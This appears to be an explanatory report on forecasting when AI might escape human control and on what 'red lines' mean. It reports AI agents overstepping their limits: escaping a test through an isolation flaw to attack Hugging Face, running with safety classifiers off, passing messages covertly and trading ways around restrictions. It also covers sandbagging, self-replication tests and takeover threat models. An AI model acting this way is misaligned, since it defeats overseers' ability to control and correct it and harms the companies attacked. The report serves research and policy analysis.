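# Forecasting when AI could pass beyond human control: public-data deadlines and the idea of a red line

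## What it means to put a date on losing control of AI

In the study of AI risk, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, as The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* recounts. Attempts to predict when this might happen, to within a year or two, are newer. Some forecasters calculate a date from published measurements of what AI can do, while some scientists and executives rely on their own judgement. Many of them, and many campaigners, call the moment a red line, a limit that AI must not cross. The date matters to governments because laws and treaties take time to write and even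 longer to have an effect.

### Three statements from September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down. In July a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) had broken out of a test at OpenAI, a rival developer, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) quotes Amodei's fear that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of this kind might be capable of "taking over the entire internet". It would use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Six to twelve months from the essay's publication is March to September 2027.

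Four days later Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, briefed members of the US Congress. Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, gives the date as 16 September. The session was closed, and the public knows of it from what Hinton told reporters. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (reprinted in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*).

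Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected such warnings. "2030 is not going to be the end of the world," he said in an interview reported in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, and he put the chance at 0%. A few days later, he said on a podcast that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of disaster was "not grounded on science", according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*. Hinton had already conceded to CNN in August that such figures amount to a "wild guess", but he replied to Huang that the same ignorance rules out a confident zero. Huang has a large stake in the answer because Nvidia sells the chips on which AI companies depend.

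The three men's predictions could all turn out to be right, because they concern different things. Amodei gave a conditional date for a capability. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes him on a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment", misalignment being the tendency of a system to pursue aims its developers did not intend. If developers fix the misalignment, the capability alone does not bring the disaster. Hinton gave a date for the end of the period in which lawmakers can usefully act. Huang denied that there would be a catastrophe by a given year. He was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and who claimed that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A swarm might become able to seize the internet in mid-2027, and the useful time for legislation might run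 out in the same months, but humanity might still survive into 2031.

Newspapers can easily blur these differences. According to the web headline of *AI-യെ നിയന്ത്രണ വിധേയമാക്കണോ?* (2026), an article in the Indian daily Mathrubhumi, Hinton predicted that AI would be beyond human control in only a year. He had actually given lawmakers a year to act. If people are still in control in September 2027, someone who read only the headline could conclude that Hinton was wrong, even though a deadline for action can pass without any visible change.

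Huang also objected to the idea of a date itself. 董 reports in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* that, on the same podcast, Huang described safety as an engineering problem that developers can solve by isolating their systems. He argued that a company which thinks it has lost control should not release its product until it has regained it. On this view, whether a company keeps control depends on its own decisions, not on the date. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside a test, and OpenAI later attributed the incident mainly to a research model it had never released, so a rule about releases would not have stopped it. Better isolation might have, which supports Huang's point, although the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the isolation.

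### What counts as loss of control

The definition requires both that the systems are outside anyone's control and that people cannot readily regain control. Most of the alarming events of 2026 meet at most the first condition. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had set up an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 joined the attack. For a while nobody was directing the agents, but people then stopped them, and Franzen notes that no catastrophic harm resulted. It was therefore a serious accident, but one from which the developer could recover.

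Misuse is different from loss of control, because someone still controls the AI, even if it is the wrong person. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies, and the AI did what they wanted. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim report by 75 experts, had already treated the two separately. It gives malicious use its own chapter and lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary product faults.

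Loss of control would depend on whether an AI could escape a closed environment, copy itself and resist being switched off, and whether it was inclined to use these abilities against people's wishes. Great ability alone is not enough, since a chess program that no human can beat does not threaten human control.

Losing control of AI would not necessarily mean human extinction. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth in place of humans, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează* reports that he said in Toronto in November that a takeover would end human sovereignty and self-determination even if everyone survived.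 Takeover in this sense is the extreme case of loss of control. A milder case might be a single system that runs on machines nobody can find, does limited damage and cannot be removed.

It is hard to say whether Amodei's botnet would count as a loss of control. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, put his warning to security specialists. One of them, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, said that an ordinary botnet costs its owner very little to run, while a swarm of AI agents constantly needs models and computing power. The company that supplies a commercial model can watch the traffic and cut it off. Open models remove that check, but somebody still has to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If he is right, a swarm could cause a catastrophe while people were still able to stop it, so control would not have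 been lost. That control would fail if agents learned to steal or earn the computing power they need.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, is the closest thing to an official assessment of how near current systems are to escaping human control. According to The Korea Times's summary, these systems show early signs of some of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk are "unusually ambiguous". The report came out in February, so it does not cover the summer's incidents. It gives no date for a loss of control, and no estimate published since has won wide acceptance.

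### Four parts of a deadline, and three dates

Others can check a claim that time is running out only if it includes four things. The first is a threshold, meaning the event or level of ability that the date refers to. There are several kinds of red line, and some are much easier to observe than others. The second is a public measure of how far present systems are from the threshold, and the third is the rate at which that distance shrinks. A forecaster can calculate a date from the distance and the rate. The fourth is an estimate of how long the response takes.

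Amodei's sentence supplies these unevenly. His threshold is "taking over the entire internet", and Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that the useful question was what "take over" means operationally. He appears to base the distance on the investigations of the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents were running with their safety classifiers switched off. He describes the rate as "accelerating" but gives no figure, and he gives no lead time, the time between starting to act and the action taking effect. Other specialists still thought the worry reasonable. One said that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. The fear may well be sound, but outsiders cannot reproduce the calculation behind the 6–12 months.

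Hinton's year, by contrast, gives the time left to act but leaves the rest vague. The closest he came to giving a rate was recalling that people used to predict superintelligence (AI far more able than people) in 30 or 50 years, then in 10 or 20, and now in only a few. This trend in opinion may follow a trend in the machines, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement of them.

The "date" of losing control of AI can mean three different days, and a hypothetical case shows how far apart they may be. Suppose that in January 2029 an AI system first becomes able to copy itself onto outside computers and keep itself running there. That is the crossing date, when a chosen threshold is reached. At first there are few copies and engineers could still delete them, but by June 2029 there are too many, in too many countries, for anyone to delete. June is the point of no return, after which people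 can no longer do much to change the outcome, even though the first visible disaster may be two years off. Now suppose that the only effective remedy is a law on data centre security, which takes 18 months to pass and put into practice. The deadline, the latest date at which action can start and still work, is then December 2027, thirteen months before the crossing date, so a government that waited to see the crossing would act too late.

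Hinton has given two of these kinds of date, a deadline and a possible crossing date. In September he gave lawmakers until roughly September 2027. In November, after hearing Christiano speak in Toronto, he said that what he had thought possible within ten years might come within 18 months, or by May 2028. It is consistent for the deadline to fall before the possible crossing. However, he did not derive one date from the other, and the eight months between them would be a very short time to pass and enforce a law.

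### The terms of a forecast

The public measure that forecasters use most is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model nearly always succeeds at the short ones and fails more often as they get longer, so the researchers fit a curve to the results and read off the length at which it succeeds half the time. A 50% horizon of eight hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person a working day, though the model may finish it in minutes. An even chance is too low to rely on for such a task, and the horizon at an 80% success rate is a good deal shorter.

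Doubling time is how long a growing quantity, such as the time horizon, takes to double. Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in growth. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold.

The doubling time itself could change through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If that happens, progress no longer depends on the pace of human researchers, and a forecast that assumes a steady doubling time will put the crossing date too late, though shortages of chips or electricity could still slow progress. People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, partly because some use the term for AI that helps its developers build the next system, and others for AI that builds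 it alone, which is a much larger step. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point at which one generation autonomously builds the next, in a passage that *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei* reproduces. Hinton told reporters in September that AI was already designing better AI, and he called that recursive self-improvement.

A careful forecast is usually a probability distribution, which spreads the chances over many possible dates, rather than a single date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a threshold is crossed by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2032, and a 20% chance that it never is. Her median, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, is the end of 2032. Her early tail, the early part of the distribution, includes the 10% chance by the end of 2027. A journalist could fairly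 report her view as either "It could happen next year" or "I expect it in the 2030s."

In September, Christiano put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, as La Nouvelle Tribune reports. That implies his median date is later than September 2029, or that he has none, because his total probability may never reach one half. By November he was speaking of a high risk within three years and a significant one within 6 to 12 months, but the published accounts give no numbers for either. He also described something like a coin toss if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. That condition matters as much as the number, but people tend to leave it out when they repeat the warning.

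### What the public can see

Outsiders who want to check a date have several kinds of data to work with:

- Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that allow anyone to compare one model with another. They stop being informative once the best models solve nearly everything in them.
- Reports by outside evaluators such as METR, including investigations of particular incidents. These depend on the access that a developer grants.
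- System cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests it went through. The developer decides what goes in.
- Estimates of computing power and revenue, which analysts piece together from company accounts, chip sales and the size of data centres. They indicate how much a developer can spend on its next model, and only loosely what the model will be able to do.
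- Surveys of researchers and forecasters, which record opinion and can include thresholds for which no measurement exists.

This list lacks much of the information that would settle the question. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was not available to the public, and no public benchmark covered it. Outsiders cannot see how capable a developer's unreleased models are, how much of its research those models do, or what its current training runs are producing. They may not hear about incidents either. In September researchers revealed that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had filled a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki with some 18,000 posts, trading answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged this only after it had become public. OpenAI agents also attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages, in May, but the press did not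 report it until four months later. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have both promised outside evaluators permanent access of the kind employees have. That should help if the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

These gaps make a forecast's date too late. If a developer's best internal model is six months ahead of anything the public can test, a crossing date estimated from public models will be about six months late, before counting other errors. Only people inside the companies know the size of this error, if anyone does. Benchmarks can instead make the date too early, because their problems are tidier than real work and a high score may overstate what a model can do outside the test.

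## What a red line is

A forecaster must define a threshold before estimating how far away it is, how fast AI is approaching it, or when AI will cross it. Campaigners, scientists and AI companies often call this threshold a red line, but they use the phrase for at least four different things. Someone who reads that AI "will cross the red line in 2027" cannot tell what is supposed to happen that year without knowing which meaning the writer intended.

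### Four meanings of one phrase

A dam's safety rules illustrate the differences. The operator forbids its staff to open the main gates without permission from the towns downstream, which is a prohibition on conduct. Under the emergency plan, the towns must evacuate if the water behind the dam reaches 95 metres, which is a threshold that triggers a response. At 90 metres, the operator must call in extra staff and get the buses ready. This is a warning level, low enough to leave time for the evacuation. Finally, the wall would break at some water height, which may be 97 metres or 110.

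The dam's operator can change the gate rule, the evacuation level and the warning level at its next meeting, but it can't change the water level at which the wall breaks by deciding to. Engineers can estimate that level, with some error, but they would learn it exactly only if the dam failed.

AI has equivalents of all four. A law that bars AI from launching nuclear weapons is a prohibition. A developer sets a capability threshold when it promises, for example, to stop training once a model can do a certain kind of research alone. A warning level is a lesser ability at which the developer should start preparing. These three exist because somebody wrote them down, but the point of no return would exist even if nobody had, and people might pass it without noticing.

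A forecast date means something different for each kind of red line. Forecasters cannot use a graph of AI progress to date the breaking of a prohibition, because that depends mostly on the decisions of whoever breaks it. They can calculate a date for a capability threshold or a warning level if someone measures the ability in question. No past cases show where the point of no return lies, so people who set a threshold in the hope that it falls safely before that point are guessing.

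In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that "these limits can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures grows and people become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). To measure progress towards the limits, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score for how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. It named no value at which developers would have to stop and show that their safeguards were adequate. A limit that rises as safeguards improve is a sensible capability threshold, but most people would expect a red line to stay fixed.

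### What the international proposals forbid

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries agreed on five red lines at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents them as a list that later meetings would add to.

| Line | What the statement rules out | What a tester would have to settle |
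|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | An AI that can copy or improve itself, or create a system at least as able, without explicit human approval and assistance | How much human involvement counts as approval and assistance |
| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase the AI's power and influence | Which increases are undue |
| Weapon development | An AI that substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions | How much better people do with the AI than without it |
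| Cyberattacks | An AI that can carry out, on its own, attacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | An AI that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross the other lines | Whether the AI's test results reflect its real abilities |

Only the line on power seeking concerns what an AI does of its own accord. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what it can do, so a model that could copy itself would cross the line even if it never tried. This helps testers, who can look for an ability in a laboratory before it does harm. It also makes the lines hard for developers to respect, because these abilities tend to come with general programming skill, which every developer wants.

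All five red lines contain a word that still needs to be defined. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without human direction, so whether they showed the forbidden ability depends on how large a loss counts as "serious", which the statement doesn't specify. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities, reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The attack fell far short of that standard, but a company that lost five million dollars in such an attack would probably consider the loss serious.

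The line on self-improvement has a similar problem. Developers already use AI to write code for the next AI, with people approving the work. If those people approve everything they see, the developer stays within the wording of the line while research goes almost as fast as it would without their approval.

Deception is last on the list, but it matters because the other lines depend on tests, and a model that hides its abilities will pass them. AI researchers call this sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is either to find ways to draw out the hidden ability or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model could do.

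The scientists in Beijing also wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. A model that needs registering has not broken any prohibition, so this part of the statement is a capability threshold with a mild response. Unlike the five lines, it could take effect as soon as a government set the threshold as a number.

The best-known campaign is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. Its signatories, more than 300 prominent people including Hinton, ask governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, which is four weeks away. The organisers define red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They don't endorse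 any particular line and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats, but they offer examples.

Six of the examples restrict what people may do with AI. They would keep nuclear launch decisions away from it and ban weapons that kill without meaningful human control. They would also ban mass surveillance and social scoring, AI that passes itself off as human, AI that generates child sexual abuse material or manipulates children, and superhuman persuasion aimed at whole populations. Four more restrict the systems themselves:

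- nobody may release, without control, an agent able to disrupt critical infrastructure;
- nobody may deploy an AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- nobody may develop an AI that can replicate or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation;
- nobody may develop an AI that people cannot switch off at once if they lose meaningful control of it.

The last two relate most directly to loss of control. A violation of the ban on nuclear launch decisions would be easier to observe than a violation of either, because a government either delegates the decision or keeps it, though outsiders may struggle to verify which. But no one could predict from trends in AI when a government would cross that line.

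*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance to distinguish restrictions on people from restrictions on AI systems. A ban on use would prohibit a police force from using AI to watch the public, even though the AI could do it. A ban on behaviour would require the developer to build an AI that refuses to carry out surveillance for anyone, including a homeowner who wants it to watch the street. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a signatory of the Global Call, similarly thinks red lines need "unity of knowing and acting, both from human and from AI".

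The campaign mixes the meanings. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as things that nobody may do under any circumstances, but it cites OpenAI's rule for very dangerous models as a sign that companies have begun to put red lines into practice. That rule is to halt development *until* OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Similarly, the companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul promised to name thresholds at which risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A company can pass such a threshold, add safeguards and continue without breaking its promise. The call also warns that "the window for meaningful intervention" is closing, which is a claim about a point of no return. A reader could easily conclude that the prohibitions, the companies' thresholds and the closing of the window all refer to one line.

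To help testers tell whether a system has crossed one of these lines, the OECD guest post suggests describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using cases to narrow the grey area between them. It considers power seeking hard to define, because an AI that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless job is also gaining resources. Self-replication looks easier to define, since a copy either exists or does not.

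The post then argues that developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will never cross a well-defined line. It proposes making them redesign the systems until they can, as regulators do with nuclear plants. The comparison is fair as a statement of what safety would require. However, a strict set of behavioural red lines would then keep much of today's AI off the market, and few of the governments that speak favourably of red lines intend that.

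Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory separate the warning from the limit more clearly. They have proposed an "AI-45° law", under which safety should improve in step with ability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. They also propose "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. In this report's terms, the yellow lines are warning levels and the red lines are capability thresholds.

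### A hard case: OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for AI that speeds up AI research. The lower one, High, is a warning level. A model reaches it when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then strengthen the model's security, and it expects by then to have made significant progress on the larger safety investments required at the next level.

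The next level is Critical, which OpenAI defines as recursive self-improvement, "i.e., fully automated AI R&D". Either of two signs is enough. One is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a generational improvement in OpenAI's models, such as from o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It says it worries that new abilities and risks would appear faster than its oversight could handle, and that people might lose control of the system. One of its tests for choosing which dangers to track is whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI is therefore trying to choose a line that comes before the point of no return, without anyone knowing where that point is.

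*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI has put the line in the wrong place. If "several months" means six, then at five times the 2024 pace OpenAI would make 30 months' worth of progress before it had to stop. The post puts the figure at roughly three years. This assumes that the speed-up stays at five times, but the post predicts that it will quickly climb to ten or twenty. The post also says that Anthropic used a twofold speed-up for its own threshold.

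OpenAI could answer that the other sign, a superhuman research agent, might come first and would trigger the halt at once. The post says that would also be too late, because the model would already do AI research better than the best people. Whether it is too late depends on how fast events move afterwards, which neither side can measure. The arithmetic is sound, though, and a line that allows two to three years' worth of progress before anyone must act leaves very little room for error.

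The post also argues that nobody could tell when a model had reached the threshold. The framework does not define a generational improvement or a superhuman research agent, and it gives no method for comparing one release with another. The post cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly methods for the first stage of training become more efficient, which has an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the best-measured trend is uncertain by a factor of three, a fivefold speed-up lasting a few months might be hard to distinguish from noise.

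Even with perfect measurements, OpenAI would be judging itself. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5, its model from spring 2026, for biological and cyber dangers and for sandbagging, but according to the post nobody outside the company checked it for self-improvement. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a company statement that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today," where RSI means recursive self-improvement. That may well be true, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of its current systems.

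The post proposes a replacement that outsiders could check. Developers would halt when METR's 50% time horizon passed two months, and an independent body would decide when that had happened. The threshold is two months because a good researcher needs about that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The hope was that, with the horizon doubling every three and a half months, this would leave roughly two years to prepare.

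This line is much clearer than OpenAI's, but it still needs work. "Two months" could mean about 340 hours of a person's working time or about 1,460 hours on the calendar. The difference is two doublings, or about seven months at the post's rate. METR counts working time, so the earlier date is the natural reading. Someone would also have to build tasks that take skilled people two months and pay people to complete them. METR's tasks are mostly software, which is only part of AI research. The post calls the number somewhat arbitrary. It mainly calls for a commitment that developers make in advance and cannot reinterpret later.

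A commenter replied that developers should stop now, because every new model shortens the path to superintelligence and makes a pause harder. The post's author agreed that this would be ideal, but thought a future line would be more politically acceptable than an immediate one. The placement of the proposed line was therefore partly a political choice, as it is for most such lines.

OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics' position on outside checks. On 16 November it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Its description of their work does not mention the separate job of deciding whether a model has reached the self-improvement threshold. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Jakub Pachocki,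 OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the Global Call, has suggested that company frameworks could eventually have to become mandatory standards, perhaps with third-party auditors.

The framework's history gives critics a reason to want this. Its first version included a Critical threshold for persuasion, at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. OpenAI removed the category in 2025 because such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz found that argument unpersuasive in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The company had also promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the revision allowed the release of even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to the LessWrong post, OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival,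 and judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

The plan for the halt was also unfinished, because OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version. OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some of these revisions may be improvements, since a rule from 2023 could easily be wrong about the models of 2026. But a forecaster who predicts when AI will reach OpenAI's Critical threshold needs to say which version she means.

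### A second hard case: copying itself

Self-replication looked like the easiest red line to test, and in December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed it. The team gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the means to operate a computer and told each to make a separate working copy of itself. One model succeeded in half of the trials and the other in nine out of ten.

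Models passed this test two years ago without any visible effect, so it probably measured something easier than the danger people have in mind when they talk about a red line. The models were working on a computer that already held their own files, and nobody tried to stop them. OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation much more broadly. An AI with this ability can survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to maintain and expand its operations, and it can cause severe harm through illegal acts along the way. Copying is one part of this, and probably the simplest. In 2025, OpenAI thought the threat was too poorly understood to set a threshold for it.

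The Beijing wording makes the result even harder to judge. It rules out an AI that can copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The researchers asked for the copies, which surely counts as approval, but they did not help with the steps. The models therefore crossed the line if the wording requires both approval and assistance, but not if either one is enough.

Later tests covered more of the process. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute split autonomous replication into its component skills and tested them separately. The best models of the time managed many of these, but they had trouble passing identity checks at companies that rent out computing power and keeping copies running for long. Far more capable models have appeared since, so these results are weak evidence of what is possible now.

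The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites a forecast that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Experts judged that AI might be able to replicate and spread on the internet by itself as early as late 2025, with a median date of 2027. The Fudan team announced in 2024 that AI had crossed a red line with nearly the same name. Both could be right, because copying a set of files is very different from surviving on the internet against opposition.

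### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked AI researchers what they thought of red lines. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response" by developers or governments if crossed, which makes it a capability threshold. They could also ask an optional question about an international treaty against AI that copies or improves itself, and could show participants the Beijing wording when they did.

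Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about whether red lines were a good response. Even supporters saw problems in making them work. The sample cannot show how opinion divides across the field, because only about one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or earlier participants' recommendations. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. An AI model sorted the transcripts into positions for the charts, and a single researcher identified the themes. The paper's abstract reports a split on red lines, but its conclusion describes scepticism.

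A forecaster at a non-profit made the objection that matters most for dating a red line: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. The two-month time horizon is an example. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected ideas to be the harder part for AI. A model might therefore complete two-month programming projects while still choosing poor experiments, and so cross the red line before the danger arrived. Or thousands of weaker agents working together might speed up research before any single model reached the two-month horizon, so the warning would come too late.

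Concrete lines can still be justified despite this drawback. Drink-driving laws set a limit for alcohol in the blood, although some people drive badly below it and others drive tolerably above it. Courts can enforce the limit because a machine can measure blood alcohol, but they could not enforce a law against being too drunk to drive well. A former employee of a leading AI company made a similar point in the interviews, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The comparison with drink-driving fails in one respect, because legislators chose the alcohol limit after studying many thousands of accidents and nobody has comparable evidence about loss of control.

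Other participants doubted that anyone could enforce a line. One thought that getting people to verify compliance would be "a nightmare", and some believed that enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried that a line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. One company researcher expected that AI might reach any near-term threshold and that it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Warning levels ease this problem, because a false alarm leads to some unneeded preparation but does not stop the work.

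Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed lines, often unprompted, and the paper reports that almost everyone favoured such measures. They wanted companies to report how much of their research was done by AI and to let outsiders see the systems they use internally. Governments would still have to decide what to do with the reports. But anyone trying to estimate when AI will reach a capability threshold needs the same information, because 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems to themselves.

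## The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that planners should worry about "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". This day comes before the kind of event people usually picture when they try to date a loss of control, such as an AI seizing a country's computer networks. It might come years before any AI holds political power. Kokotajlo was thinking partly of people choosing careers. Someone who spends six years training for work on AI safety gets little use from it if the chance to help ends after four, even if the takeover is ten years away.

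He gave three examples of how it could be too late while people still seemed to be in charge:

- A company has built an AI more capable than people and keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Rivals will soon finish their own versions, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy. They earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power.
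- AI tools for persuasion have made politics so tribal that neither governments nor developers will take the risk seriously.

Of the three examples, only the isolated AI is very powerful. In the other two, the obstacle is political, so measuring what AI can do would not reveal it. Political obstacles are also less clearly permanent. Tobacco companies were rich and well connected for decades, but governments eventually regulated them.

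Kokotajlo built on a remark by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival. Ord said people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time when the disaster happens. He mentioned climate change, whose effects are so delayed that the world could pass a point of no return long before the worst damage occurs.

The date of the point of no return depends on who "we" refers to in the definition. Researchers who can only publish papers may lose their influence years before a government that can close data centres does. A claim that the point of no return falls in 2028 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who would act and what measures they could take.

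Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases in which it would be impossible. He argues that preparation can move some cases from the second group to the first. For instance, governments could install switches that let people physically shut down power stations, whatever the software does.

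### Would the economy give a warning?

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that nobody should count on an economic boom coming before the danger, even though an AI capable of taking over would presumably be able to make a lot of money first. Improvements in AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two may require different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the abilities and the delays match.

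He thought the economy could easily be the slower of the two. To speed up growth worldwide, companies must replace a great deal of human work, which requires AI that is cheaper than the workers. They also need years to design products, test them and build factories. Political influence, by contrast, could come from one system that costs a million dollars a day to run. That system might only have to persuade the authorities that its safeguards work and that its critics are paranoid, without conquering anything. After that, its position would improve with time.

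Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and in his opinion other peoples could no longer do much about it. Yet world output did not really take off until around 1850. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. He pointed to a rate of 0.14% a year in British population figures. Sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, that rate would have meant growth of about 4,000 times, while rough estimates of actual growth are nearer 50 times. Someone with good figures might therefore have seen the change coming. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

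A more general objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous, so some of the useful ways should come first and show up in the growth figures. Kokotajlo replied that growth would speed up noticeably only once AI had automated perhaps 30% of human tasks (an illustrative figure), and that by then it might well be able to do something irreversible too. His case is weaker if AI also shortens product development, because the economy would then respond within months. He agreed that the market value of leading AI companies would be a better guide than world output, presumably because investors pay for profits they expect later.

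He thought it entirely possible that growth would accelerate before the point of no return, and he never claimed to have settled the order. Growth figures are therefore poor evidence of how much time is left, whether they show ordinary growth or a sudden boom.

### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

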